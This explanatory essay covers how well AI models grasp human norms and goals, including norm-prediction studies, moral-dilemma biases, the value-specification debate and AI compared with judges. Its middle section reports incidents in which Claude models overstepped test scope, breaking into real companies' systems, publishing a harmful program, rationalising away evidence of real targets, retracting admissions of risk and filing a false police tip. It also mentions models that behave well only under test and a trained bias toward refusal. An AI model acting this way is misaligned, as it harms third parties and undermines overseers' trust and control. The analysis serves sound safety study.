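*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the unwritten rules of everyday life. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 had to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the group's averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 96% of the people.

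The comparison favours the models because the people gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. If half the raters give a scenario 3 and the other half give it 7, the average is 5. A model that predicts 5 has no error, while every person is off by 2 without having misunderstood anything. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people also estimated the average, and models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when estimating an average.

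The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues compared the errors of each pair of models across all 555 scenarios and found correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. This makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. Averaging the estimates of two models with equally large errors reduces the typical error by about 29% if the errors are independent, but by only about 11% if they correlate at 0.6. People's errors are more varied, so averaging many people's estimates helps a great deal. The follow-up found that combining people with models worked best.

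#### Ninety societies

All of those ratings came from the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a given behaviour more acceptable. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

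The models did better on some behaviours than others, with GPT-5's correlation at 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar, which would give models more to learn from. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models identified the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States.

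Most of the survey's respondents were students, so they did not represent their societies, although comparing GPT-5 with only the students gave similar results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, and the two models that did reason had slightly higher correlations. More reasoning or newer models might do better, but nobody seems to have tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. For now, the American results don't justify trusting a model to judge whether an asylum applicant behaved as people in her home region would expect.

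A decision about someone who breaks a norm may also depend on how others would react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions of these reactions with people's. Models predicted more punishment and interference than people did. Open models overestimated how often acquaintances would gossip by up to 66%, and closed models overestimated contempt from acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%.

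### The average and the reasons behind it

A model could predict an average rating because it has learned which words go with approval, or because it understands why people approve. The two usually lead to the same answer, but they differ for mumbling at the movies. Americans gave it an average of 4.0 out of 9, while the four models' estimates ranged from 1.0 to 1.9. "Mumble" has unpleasant associations, so a prediction based on them will be low. But the reason to be quiet in a cinema is to avoid disturbing other people, and someone who has to speak there disturbs them least by mumbling. Anyone who reasoned from the purpose of the rule would therefore expect people to be more tolerant of mumbling than the word suggests.

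Strimling and colleagues offer this explanation but call it speculative. Their prompt told the models to give only a number, so the study can't show whether thinking about the reasons would have improved their answers. Reading in church is another example. People rated it 6.4, probably with hymns and prayers in mind. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated about 2.4, and GPT-5 about 8.

Even perfectly predicting people's average rating of an action would not be enough for many social decisions. People rightly think it is rude to answer a phone during a hearing, but a father whose daughter is in surgery has a good excuse. Someone who knows why the rule exists can see that it matters less in his case. The average rating of "answering a phone during a hearing" doesn't account for his situation, and the more unusual a person's circumstances are, the less likely anyone is to have collected ratings of them.

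### Groups with a history

Some norms belong to a single team or committee. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, argue that an AI system can't properly assist a group's discussion if it knows only what people said in it. Members of a project team may know that one objection came from an important stakeholder the group usually defers to. A newcomer who reads a summary of the arguments would miss this unless a senior colleague explained it.

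Cho and colleagues base their argument on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors, who have long discussions about what articles should include. To make sense of a discussion, the editors used the arguments, people and community rules that appeared in it. They also relied on context from outside it, such as how the community applies a rule in practice, the participants' experience and past relationships, and knowledge of the topic. Cho and colleagues draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that explaining what people do means finding the meaning they themselves attach to it. Two editors may read the same rule differently, so a system would need information about the rule, each editor's reading of it, and what the group eventually settled on.

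A system without this knowledge might leave out a minority's objection because it looks unimportant, and the group might then act on an agreement it never reached. The system might also favour people whose writing it can easily process. Cho and colleagues admit that they don't know whether supplying the missing context would solve the problem. They recommend that systems find and organise material, link every summary to the original comments, and leave the final interpretation to people. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare summaries made with and without the context, so it is unclear how much difference the context makes. Much of this context is also never written down, and a group may not want to tell a machine which members everyone defers to.

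### Moral dilemmas

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 moral dilemmas to several models and 285 Americans in one experiment from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). When a dilemma set a moral rule against better consequences, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing, known as omission bias, than the people did.

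Another experiment varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most models leaned towards "no" in either case, and people didn't. This differs from omission bias, which is a preference for not acting. For example, a model might say yes 20% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 40% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It would then recommend reporting in 20% of cases with the first wording and 60% with the second. The average of 40% shows a mild preference for inaction. The difference of 40 points comes from the wording alone, and a person who asked both questions could easily receive a "no" to each.

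Cheung and her colleagues found the same biases with everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. They compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. That is plausible, since refusing or advising against something is often the safe choice for a chatbot. The models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. An agency could easily test its own model by asking every question both ways.

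The opposite error is to give the same verdict when the case has changed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, also from 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of moral scenarios. Changing "cats" to "rats" in a sentence about setting traps, for example, alters one letter, but most people would judge the act quite differently. The models' ratings did not change as people's did, even though models can closely match people's ratings of the original scenarios. The two studies suggest that these models did not reliably distinguish wording changes that should affect a moral judgment from those that shouldn't.

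In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Nature* that developers should test directly for moral competence, which means giving morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They distinguish this from moral performance, which requires only that the answers be appropriate. One of their examples is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A good answer might discuss what it would mean for the child to have a grandfather who is also the biological father. A model that objects to the donation as incest has reacted to a superficial resemblance, since nobody in the case commits incest.

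Asking models to explain their answers would not be enough to test competence, because a model can describe a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. A better test changes one morally relevant fact and checks whether the verdict changes, then changes an irrelevant one and checks that the verdict stays the same. The testers have to agree on which facts are relevant. They will usually agree about traps and sperm donation, but people who disagree about whether a parent's religion should count in a custody case will also disagree about which model passed. Haas and her colleagues recognise this difficulty and note that models serve people around the world with different moral views.

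### Grief and humiliation

Some philosophers think that understanding requires something like conscious imagination, so a model that had read everything ever written about grief still couldn't understand a widow. Chen and colleagues illustrate this view with the size of the Sun. People can know that it is 1.3 million times as big as the Earth and still understand this much better when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Similarly, a clerk who has been humiliated in public may see at once why a claimant would rather lose money than describe her illness in a crowded waiting room, because he can imagine being in her place. On this view, a system that has never felt shame can't imagine that.

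Others would say that having felt something is only one way of learning about it. Doctors treat pain they have never had, and they learn a lot about it by listening to patients. Experience can also mislead. A man who was devastated by his father's death may badly misjudge a woman who is relieved by hers. Strimling and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the strongest theories of this kind, which hold that social understanding requires direct experience of social situations. Weaker versions allow people, and presumably models, to learn from what others write about their experiences.

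The second view is the more convincing account of how to predict what people feel and do, but it implies that a model depends on how honestly and how often people write about a feeling. All four models in the American study overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies, perhaps because films and novels often show such kisses but rarely show them annoying other people in the audience. Written evidence about humiliation may be even less reliable, since people who feel it often tell nobody. A model could then be wrong about the claimants who are least likely to complain. Testimony from people who have been humiliated might correct this, without the model having to feel anything.

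The widow may want more than prediction, however. If she asks whether the person handling her case understands, she may be asking whether they have ever lost anyone. A model can't truthfully say it has, no matter how well it predicts what she will find painful.

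## Do AI systems misread human goals, or read them correctly and not follow them?

When an AI system does something nobody wanted, it may have misunderstood what people wanted, or it may have understood and done something else anyway. The two faults can look the same from the outside. In the 2026 incidents that researchers have examined most closely, the models usually had the knowledge they needed, but that knowledge had too little influence on their actions.

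People who debate this often ask whether a system "cares" about something. Without implying feelings, we can say a system cares about bystanders if learning that they are in danger changes what it does. This suggests that researchers can tell whether a system misunderstood a goal or understood it but didn't follow it by giving the system the information it seemed to lack and changing nothing else. If it then behaves well, it had probably misunderstood, but if it describes the danger correctly and carries on, better understanding was not enough.

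### Wishes granted to the letter

The older worry was that machines would do exactly what they are told. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device that resets time until the future fits the user's description. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The device blows up the building, which throws her a long way. It also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids any future in which the button is pressed. A burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button, and because he never presses it, the device counts this as a good outcome.

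The user wanted his mother alive and unhurt, and many other things he would have named if asked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, made the same point in 2017 with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Suppose the broom's only goal is to maximise the chance that the cauldron is full. One plan has a 99% chance of filling it and leaves the floor dry, while another has a 99.9% chance and floods the house. The broom will choose the flood because its goal gives no weight to the floor. Mickey could add a penalty for wet floors, but he would also have to account for the furniture, the neighbours and everything else he values.

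In a 2022 essay for *Quanta Magazine*, Melanie Mitchell argued that a machine needs human-like concepts before anyone can get it to act in accordance with human values. She argued that ideas such as kindness are too complex and depend too much on context for machines to learn them by observing what people do, as some researchers had hoped. A nurse who tells a frightened patient the whole truth at once and a nurse who waits until morning may both be kind, but a machine that only records what they say cannot identify what their actions have in common. Mitchell called a grasp of such concepts an essential first step, which leaves open whether it would be enough.

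### The genie that knows

Critics of the older worry thought it contradicted itself. A machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely be clever enough to know that nobody wants their mother blown out of a building. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, answered that the genie knows but doesn't care. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A very intelligent machine could work out what its makers meant.
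2. What it does depends on the goals it has, and its makers set those before it was so intelligent.
3. Knowing what its makers meant will change its behaviour only if its goals already give weight to what they meant.
4. Therefore, understanding people's wishes doesn't by itself lead a machine to fulfil them.

MIRI's researchers often compared AI that understands human goals but doesn't follow them with human use of contraception. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway because they have other aims.

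The argument is sound, but it shows only that a machine which understands us isn't guaranteed to do what we want, not that it is likely to ignore us. That likelihood depends on how developers build the machine, and Bensinger was thinking of a programmer who writes its goal by hand. Developers of language models work in a different order. A model first learns a great deal about what people want in pre-training, and developers then train it to act on instructions.

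### What GPT-4 changed

Ten years later, Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that language models had removed part of the problem. He pointed out that an instruction can fail because it doesn't capture what the speaker wants or because the listener doesn't want to obey it. He thought that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard to solve for AI, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it generally followed instructions as the person meant them.

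The dispute quickly became confused because many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would not understand human values. He repeatedly said he wasn't. His claim was about writing down what people value in a form that a computer can use. A machine might understand our values but lie about them or stay silent, and then a programmer couldn't use its understanding. But anyone could get GPT-4's judgments by asking for them.

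Bensinger replied that programmers could always have asked a person, so it was unclear what problem asking a model would solve. In his view, the hard part had been getting the right content into a machine's goals, not its beliefs. This is a good objection to the idea that GPT-4 solved anything fundamental. But unlike a person, a model can answer millions of questions during a model's training, so Barnett was right that the difference has practical value.

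Each side has conceded something. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that a good list of what people value wouldn't make a machine pursue those things. A year later he called his own wording careless and restated his main point more simply, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and do not take them to a literal extreme. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that parts of his 2013 essay were wrong or confusing. Soares granted that humanity isn't completely foreign to language models, which rules out one possible reason to worry about them.

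Barnett also predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling the cauldron or at any similar task.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

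In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

At first Anthropic accepted this. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise, which would make them simple misunderstandings. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it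 to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

#### What Mythos 5 could tell

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real after only about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that publishing the program in the real library would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. So the model had the relevant concepts and knew the rule before it broke it.

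The researchers then replayed the incident from chosen points with altered evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real about 88% of the time when given stronger signs that the internet was real, up from about 11% without them. But it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. We would expect this result if the main problem was not a lack of understanding.

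However, when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It therefore took harm to real people into account, avoiding it when it was certain but accepting a serious risk of it.

Mythos 5 sometimes recognized that an action might cause harm and continued anyway. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, after saying that it would not take the step if the target were real. The estimate may have been reasonable, but the model should not have continued, just as a hunter who is 95% sure that a shape in the bushes is a deer should not shoot. When asked why it was continuing, the model called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In general, when the model admitted some possibility of harm and the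 researchers asked why it was going on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

Mythos 5 both misread human goals and failed to follow goals it had understood, but the second fault seems to have caused much of the first. After working toward a goal for hours, it interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. Anthropic found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest, but did find some hints of unstated doubt when examining its internal state, which it considers inconclusive.

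#### Permission and a way out

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and recognised that it was real, but still assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed this case with additions to see what would stop the model.

| What researchers added | Replays in which the model engaged with the real site | Replays in which it did more than read |
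|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, because the model had already identified it as real, but information about permission made a large difference. This suggests that the model misunderstood what the testers had authorised, and that the misunderstanding was easy to correct. But Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when researchers asked who exactly had given it, the model always answered that nobody had. The model may also have given too little weight to finding out whether it had permission.

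In the third case, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. After breaking into an outside system, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, which suggests that this was not simply a misunderstanding that the model corrected as soon as it could. In another test, researchers told the model that it could abandon the task without penalty if its environment had broken down. It then always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had disappeared.

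In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task once it could no longer reach its target, but a fault in the set-up kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other targets and broke into an outside system. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others. Someone who saw only the break-in would have had no reason to treat it differently from Mythos 5's actions.

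#### The broom again

None of the models in the four incidents pursued a secret aim. This distinguishes the incidents from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given and didn't try to hide what they did, but they gave too little weight to what the testers had left unsaid.

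This closely resembles the story of the broom, and it counts against Barnett's prediction. No tester who asks for a hidden password wants an attack on a stranger's database, and the models could have produced that answer if asked. But Barnett's more modest claim still holds: language models usually do what people mean. The incidents involved seven test runs, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out an attack.

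A faulty connection does not fully explain this behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The incidents don't fully fit Bensinger's 2013 argument or Mitchell's 2022 one. More human-like concepts would probably not have stopped Mythos 5, which already had the ones it needed. But Bensinger's genie understands what people want and doesn't care, while Mythos 5 seems to have understood its situation less well because of what it was trying to do. This supports Mitchell's doubt that a machine's intelligence could be so separate from its goals, since a model's aims can evidently distort its picture of the world, as people's aims do.

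### A tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

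Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

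Persistence doesn't explain the false tip very well, because filling in a form is an obvious example of something to do on a page that has one. The model may not have understood that "example" meant something harmless, or that a person might read what it sent. It may also have known both and disregarded them. The act fits either explanation. Researchers could use the method they used on Mythos 5 and ask a fresh copy of Haiku what happens to a tip sent through that page. If the copy answers that detectives may investigate it, the researchers could rerun the task with that information added to the form. If the model then left the form alone, it would have needed a reminder, but if it still sent a tip, it would have a more serious fault.

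### Why the remedy depends on the fault

If a system misunderstands a goal, people can explain it. Opus 4.7 needed one sentence about what was off limits. But someone has to think of that sentence beforehand. Yudkowsky's user had the same problem with his wish, although a model that understands ordinary language needs far fewer such sentences than the device did. A system can also ask, if it notices that it doesn't know.

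Explanations help less when a system already understands a goal but doesn't follow it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The reminder was still in the text the model was working from, but the model's own recent activity had more influence on what it did next.

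To fix this second fault, developers have to change what training rewards. Anthropic has built exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this and stopping. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it, which it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The scores come from a small set of simulated situations, and another model did the grading, but the difference is in the hoped-for direction.

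Showing that such training has worked is harder. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how they would act if the surroundings were real. Better understanding may make this problem worse, since a model that is good at recognising tests could behave well only during them.

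The same question can arise in an ordinary office. Suppose a benefits agency tells a model to clear a backlog by Friday, and the model closes 200 claims with missing documents, even though the claimants had letters giving them until the end of the month. If the letters weren't in the files, adding them should fix the problem. If they were, and the model wrote that these claims "appear inactive", more information would probably achieve little. The agency could test which explanation is right by running old claims through the model with and without the letters. If the model closes as many claims either way, staff should stop rewriting the instructions and take away its power to close claims.

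## Must a decision-maker understand in order to decide well for others?

A decision-maker doesn't always have to understand people to decide well for them. When everyone agrees on what to predict, a simple formula that understands nothing often does at least as well as an experienced official. But someone has to choose what the formula predicts, notice the cases it doesn't fit, and take responsibility for the result, and all three are much harder without understanding.

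### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. An expert could study the person's file and form an opinion, or a clerk could put a few facts from the file into a formula. In the twenty or so studies Meehl found, the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and behaviour. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) reports that the formulas in those studies were about 10% more accurate on average, though experts did better in a few, and the two were about equal in the three studies of reoffending that tracked accuracy.

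Formulas do well partly because they weigh the same facts in the same way every time. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight can beat experts, if someone has picked sensible factors. Picking those factors takes understanding, even though applying the formula doesn't.

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial makes a prediction of this kind. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict this from facts such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. Their data covered 758,027 New York City cases, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026).

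Checking whether the program did better than the judges was hard, because nobody knows whether the defendants the judges jailed would have returned to court. But the courts assigned cases to lenient and strict judges more or less at random, so both saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the program choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would, and count how many of the rest had missed their court dates. They estimated that the program could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

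*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes where the judges went wrong. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. A second program, which the researchers trained to copy the judges, also did better than the judges. It had learned their habits without their inconsistency, so the harm from that inconsistency apparently outweighed the benefit of their extra insight into individual defendants.

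Officials may also use less of their understanding than they think. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. US courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes, but they seem to rely on two. Asylum decisions vary greatly between judges who receive cases at random, and some judges seem to avoid long runs of the same decision, as if a refusal were due after several approvals in a row.

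Finding common ground among people who disagree seems to require more understanding than predicting missed court dates. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that an AI system could do this too. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Members preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants, so professionals might have done better. Members could reject any statement they disliked, but a defendant can't reject a bail decision.

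These results strongly suggest that understanding is often unnecessary, but they don't show that any formula is good enough. In one study, the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score that many US courts use, made more errors than judges deciding alone and recommended cash bail too often. The New York comparison was also unusually straightforward because the law gave judges a single question with a measurable answer.

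### Accurate about the wrong thing

A formula can learn to predict only what somebody has recorded. Often this is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Courts can't observe every crime, for example, so many programs predict re-arrest, which also depends on how many police officers work in an area.

Suppose a health service wants to give extra help to the people who need it most, and uses recorded spending to find them. It serves two groups with the same needs, spread evenly from 0 to 20. In the first group, spending equals need. People in the second group see doctors less often, and their spending is 30% lower for the same need. The service helps everyone whose spending is above 8. People in the first group qualify once their need passes 8, but people in the second qualify only once their need passes 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4. As a result, 60% of the first group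 will get help but only 43% of the second.

More accurate prediction doesn't help, because a program that predicted everyone's spending perfectly would produce the same figures. The mistake was to treat spending as a measure of need. To find that mistake, someone has to know or suspect that the second group spends less for reasons unrelated to health.

A proxy can also get worse once people respond to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, a clinic could order unnecessary tests costing 2.5 for patients with a need of 6. The patients' spending would rise to 8.5, and they would qualify for help without being any sicker. If places were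 limited, these patients might displace people who needed the help more.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a program widely used in US health care had the same fault as the spending rule. It chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. It didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The program automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores, and at that threshold Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

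The repair was fairly simple. When the researchers and the program's maker changed it to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. The new version understood illness and poverty no better than the old one, but the people who changed it understood them better and had unusual access to both the scores and the patients' medical records. A hospital that checked only whether the program predicted costs well would have found nothing wrong.

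### Calculation and judgment

Some people think that certain decisions are not a matter of prediction, and choosing a better target to predict doesn't answer them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made this case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires human judgment. He argued that we ought not to let a computer do a judge's work even if it could, because some work calls for respect and understanding between people. He therefore thought that the computer scientist John McCarthy had missed the point when he asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

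In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith (2019) calls the two abilities reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation AI excels at. Judgment, Smith says, requires a commitment to the world itself, not just to a representation of it. For example, a social worker with judgment treats a file as a description of a family, and visits the family when something in the file doesn't make sense. Current models can do part of this, since GPT-6 Astra compared its predictions with what happened in the games it played. But Claude Mythos 5 fits Smith's worry, because it gave too little weight to good evidence that its target was a real company.

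The philosopher Scott Robbins focuses on what a machine produces rather than what goes on inside it, and he would allow machines to give descriptive outputs but not evaluative ones. Doctors can check whether a description such as "This X-ray shows a fracture" is true. There is nothing independent to check an evaluation such as "This applicant is suitable" against, because people first have to decide what makes someone suitable. The test is useful, but an evaluation can easily pass for a description. For example, calling a predicted 35% risk of reoffending "high risk" involves a choice about which mistakes matter more.

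Meehl himself described a problem for formulas that make no evaluations. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would change the prediction, but the formula can't, because nobody thought to include broken legs. Experts, on the other hand, tend to see such exceptions too often. In research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations, apparently by using details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed too many people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave.

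A language model is better placed than Meehl's formula, because its input can mention the broken leg and it can infer that the person will probably stay at home. But it may make this inference in one case and not in the next, just as it applies other concepts inconsistently even when it can explain them.

Someone also has to answer for the cases a rule gets wrong. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) imagines a young woman who comes to a hospital with chest pain. The guidelines class her as low-risk because of her age and sex, so a nurse places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh blames the people who wrote them. She would let computers make "derivative" decisions, which apply existing rules, but not "original" ones, such as writing the rules. She counts judges' rulings as derivative,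 though she admits the line between the two is often blurred.

### Models in the place of judges

Two experiments show how much a judge can add to the rules. The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran gave language models cases that other researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2026; working paper January 2025), GPT-4o ruled on the appeal of a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions, he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, while in others he ridiculed the court. These differences should not have mattered legally. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

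When the earlier ruling supported the conviction of the remorseful commander, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. Law students did so about 91% of the time and federal judges about 40%. Overall, GPT-4o and the 91 students tended to follow the earlier ruling, while the 31 judges showed little sign of doing so and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o had read only summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some details that made the defendant sympathetic. But in 12 of 14 further tests, most of them on newer models and several with the full documents, the model tested still decided more like the students than like the judges.

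The second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), concerned an ordinary car accident. A court had set damages for a passenger's pain and other losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. In some versions, the judge had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the closest relationship to the case, usually the one where both parties live.

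GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Some got a fact wrong, such as where the passenger lived. The judges also applied the cap in only 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that these judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. The standard arguably let them consider other connections, such as where the driver had rented the car, so some of the answers scored as errors may have been legitimate.

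Legal scholars call strict rule-following formalism. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many realists think they should. Posner and Saran infer from the war crimes case that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students, whom few people would want as judges. This inference is weak because students, though they lack many skills that judges need, could still be better at ignoring a defendant's remorse when the law says it is irrelevant.

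The accident case is a better argument for discretion. A legislature that wanted a firm limit on damages would prefer GPT-5, which always applied the cap when the law called for it, but one that chose a loose standard so that judges could prevent harsh results would have reason to prefer the judges, despite their mistakes. The experiment can't show which was the better decision-maker, because that depends on what the law is for.

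Posner and Saran suspect that models learn from legal texts an official story in which judges only apply the law. Instructions did little to change how the model decided. When they told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the remorseful commander's conviction every time, and used policy arguments to justify the same result. A developer could perhaps train a model to use discretion, but would first have to decide when the model should use it. Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026.

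### True reasons and moral weight

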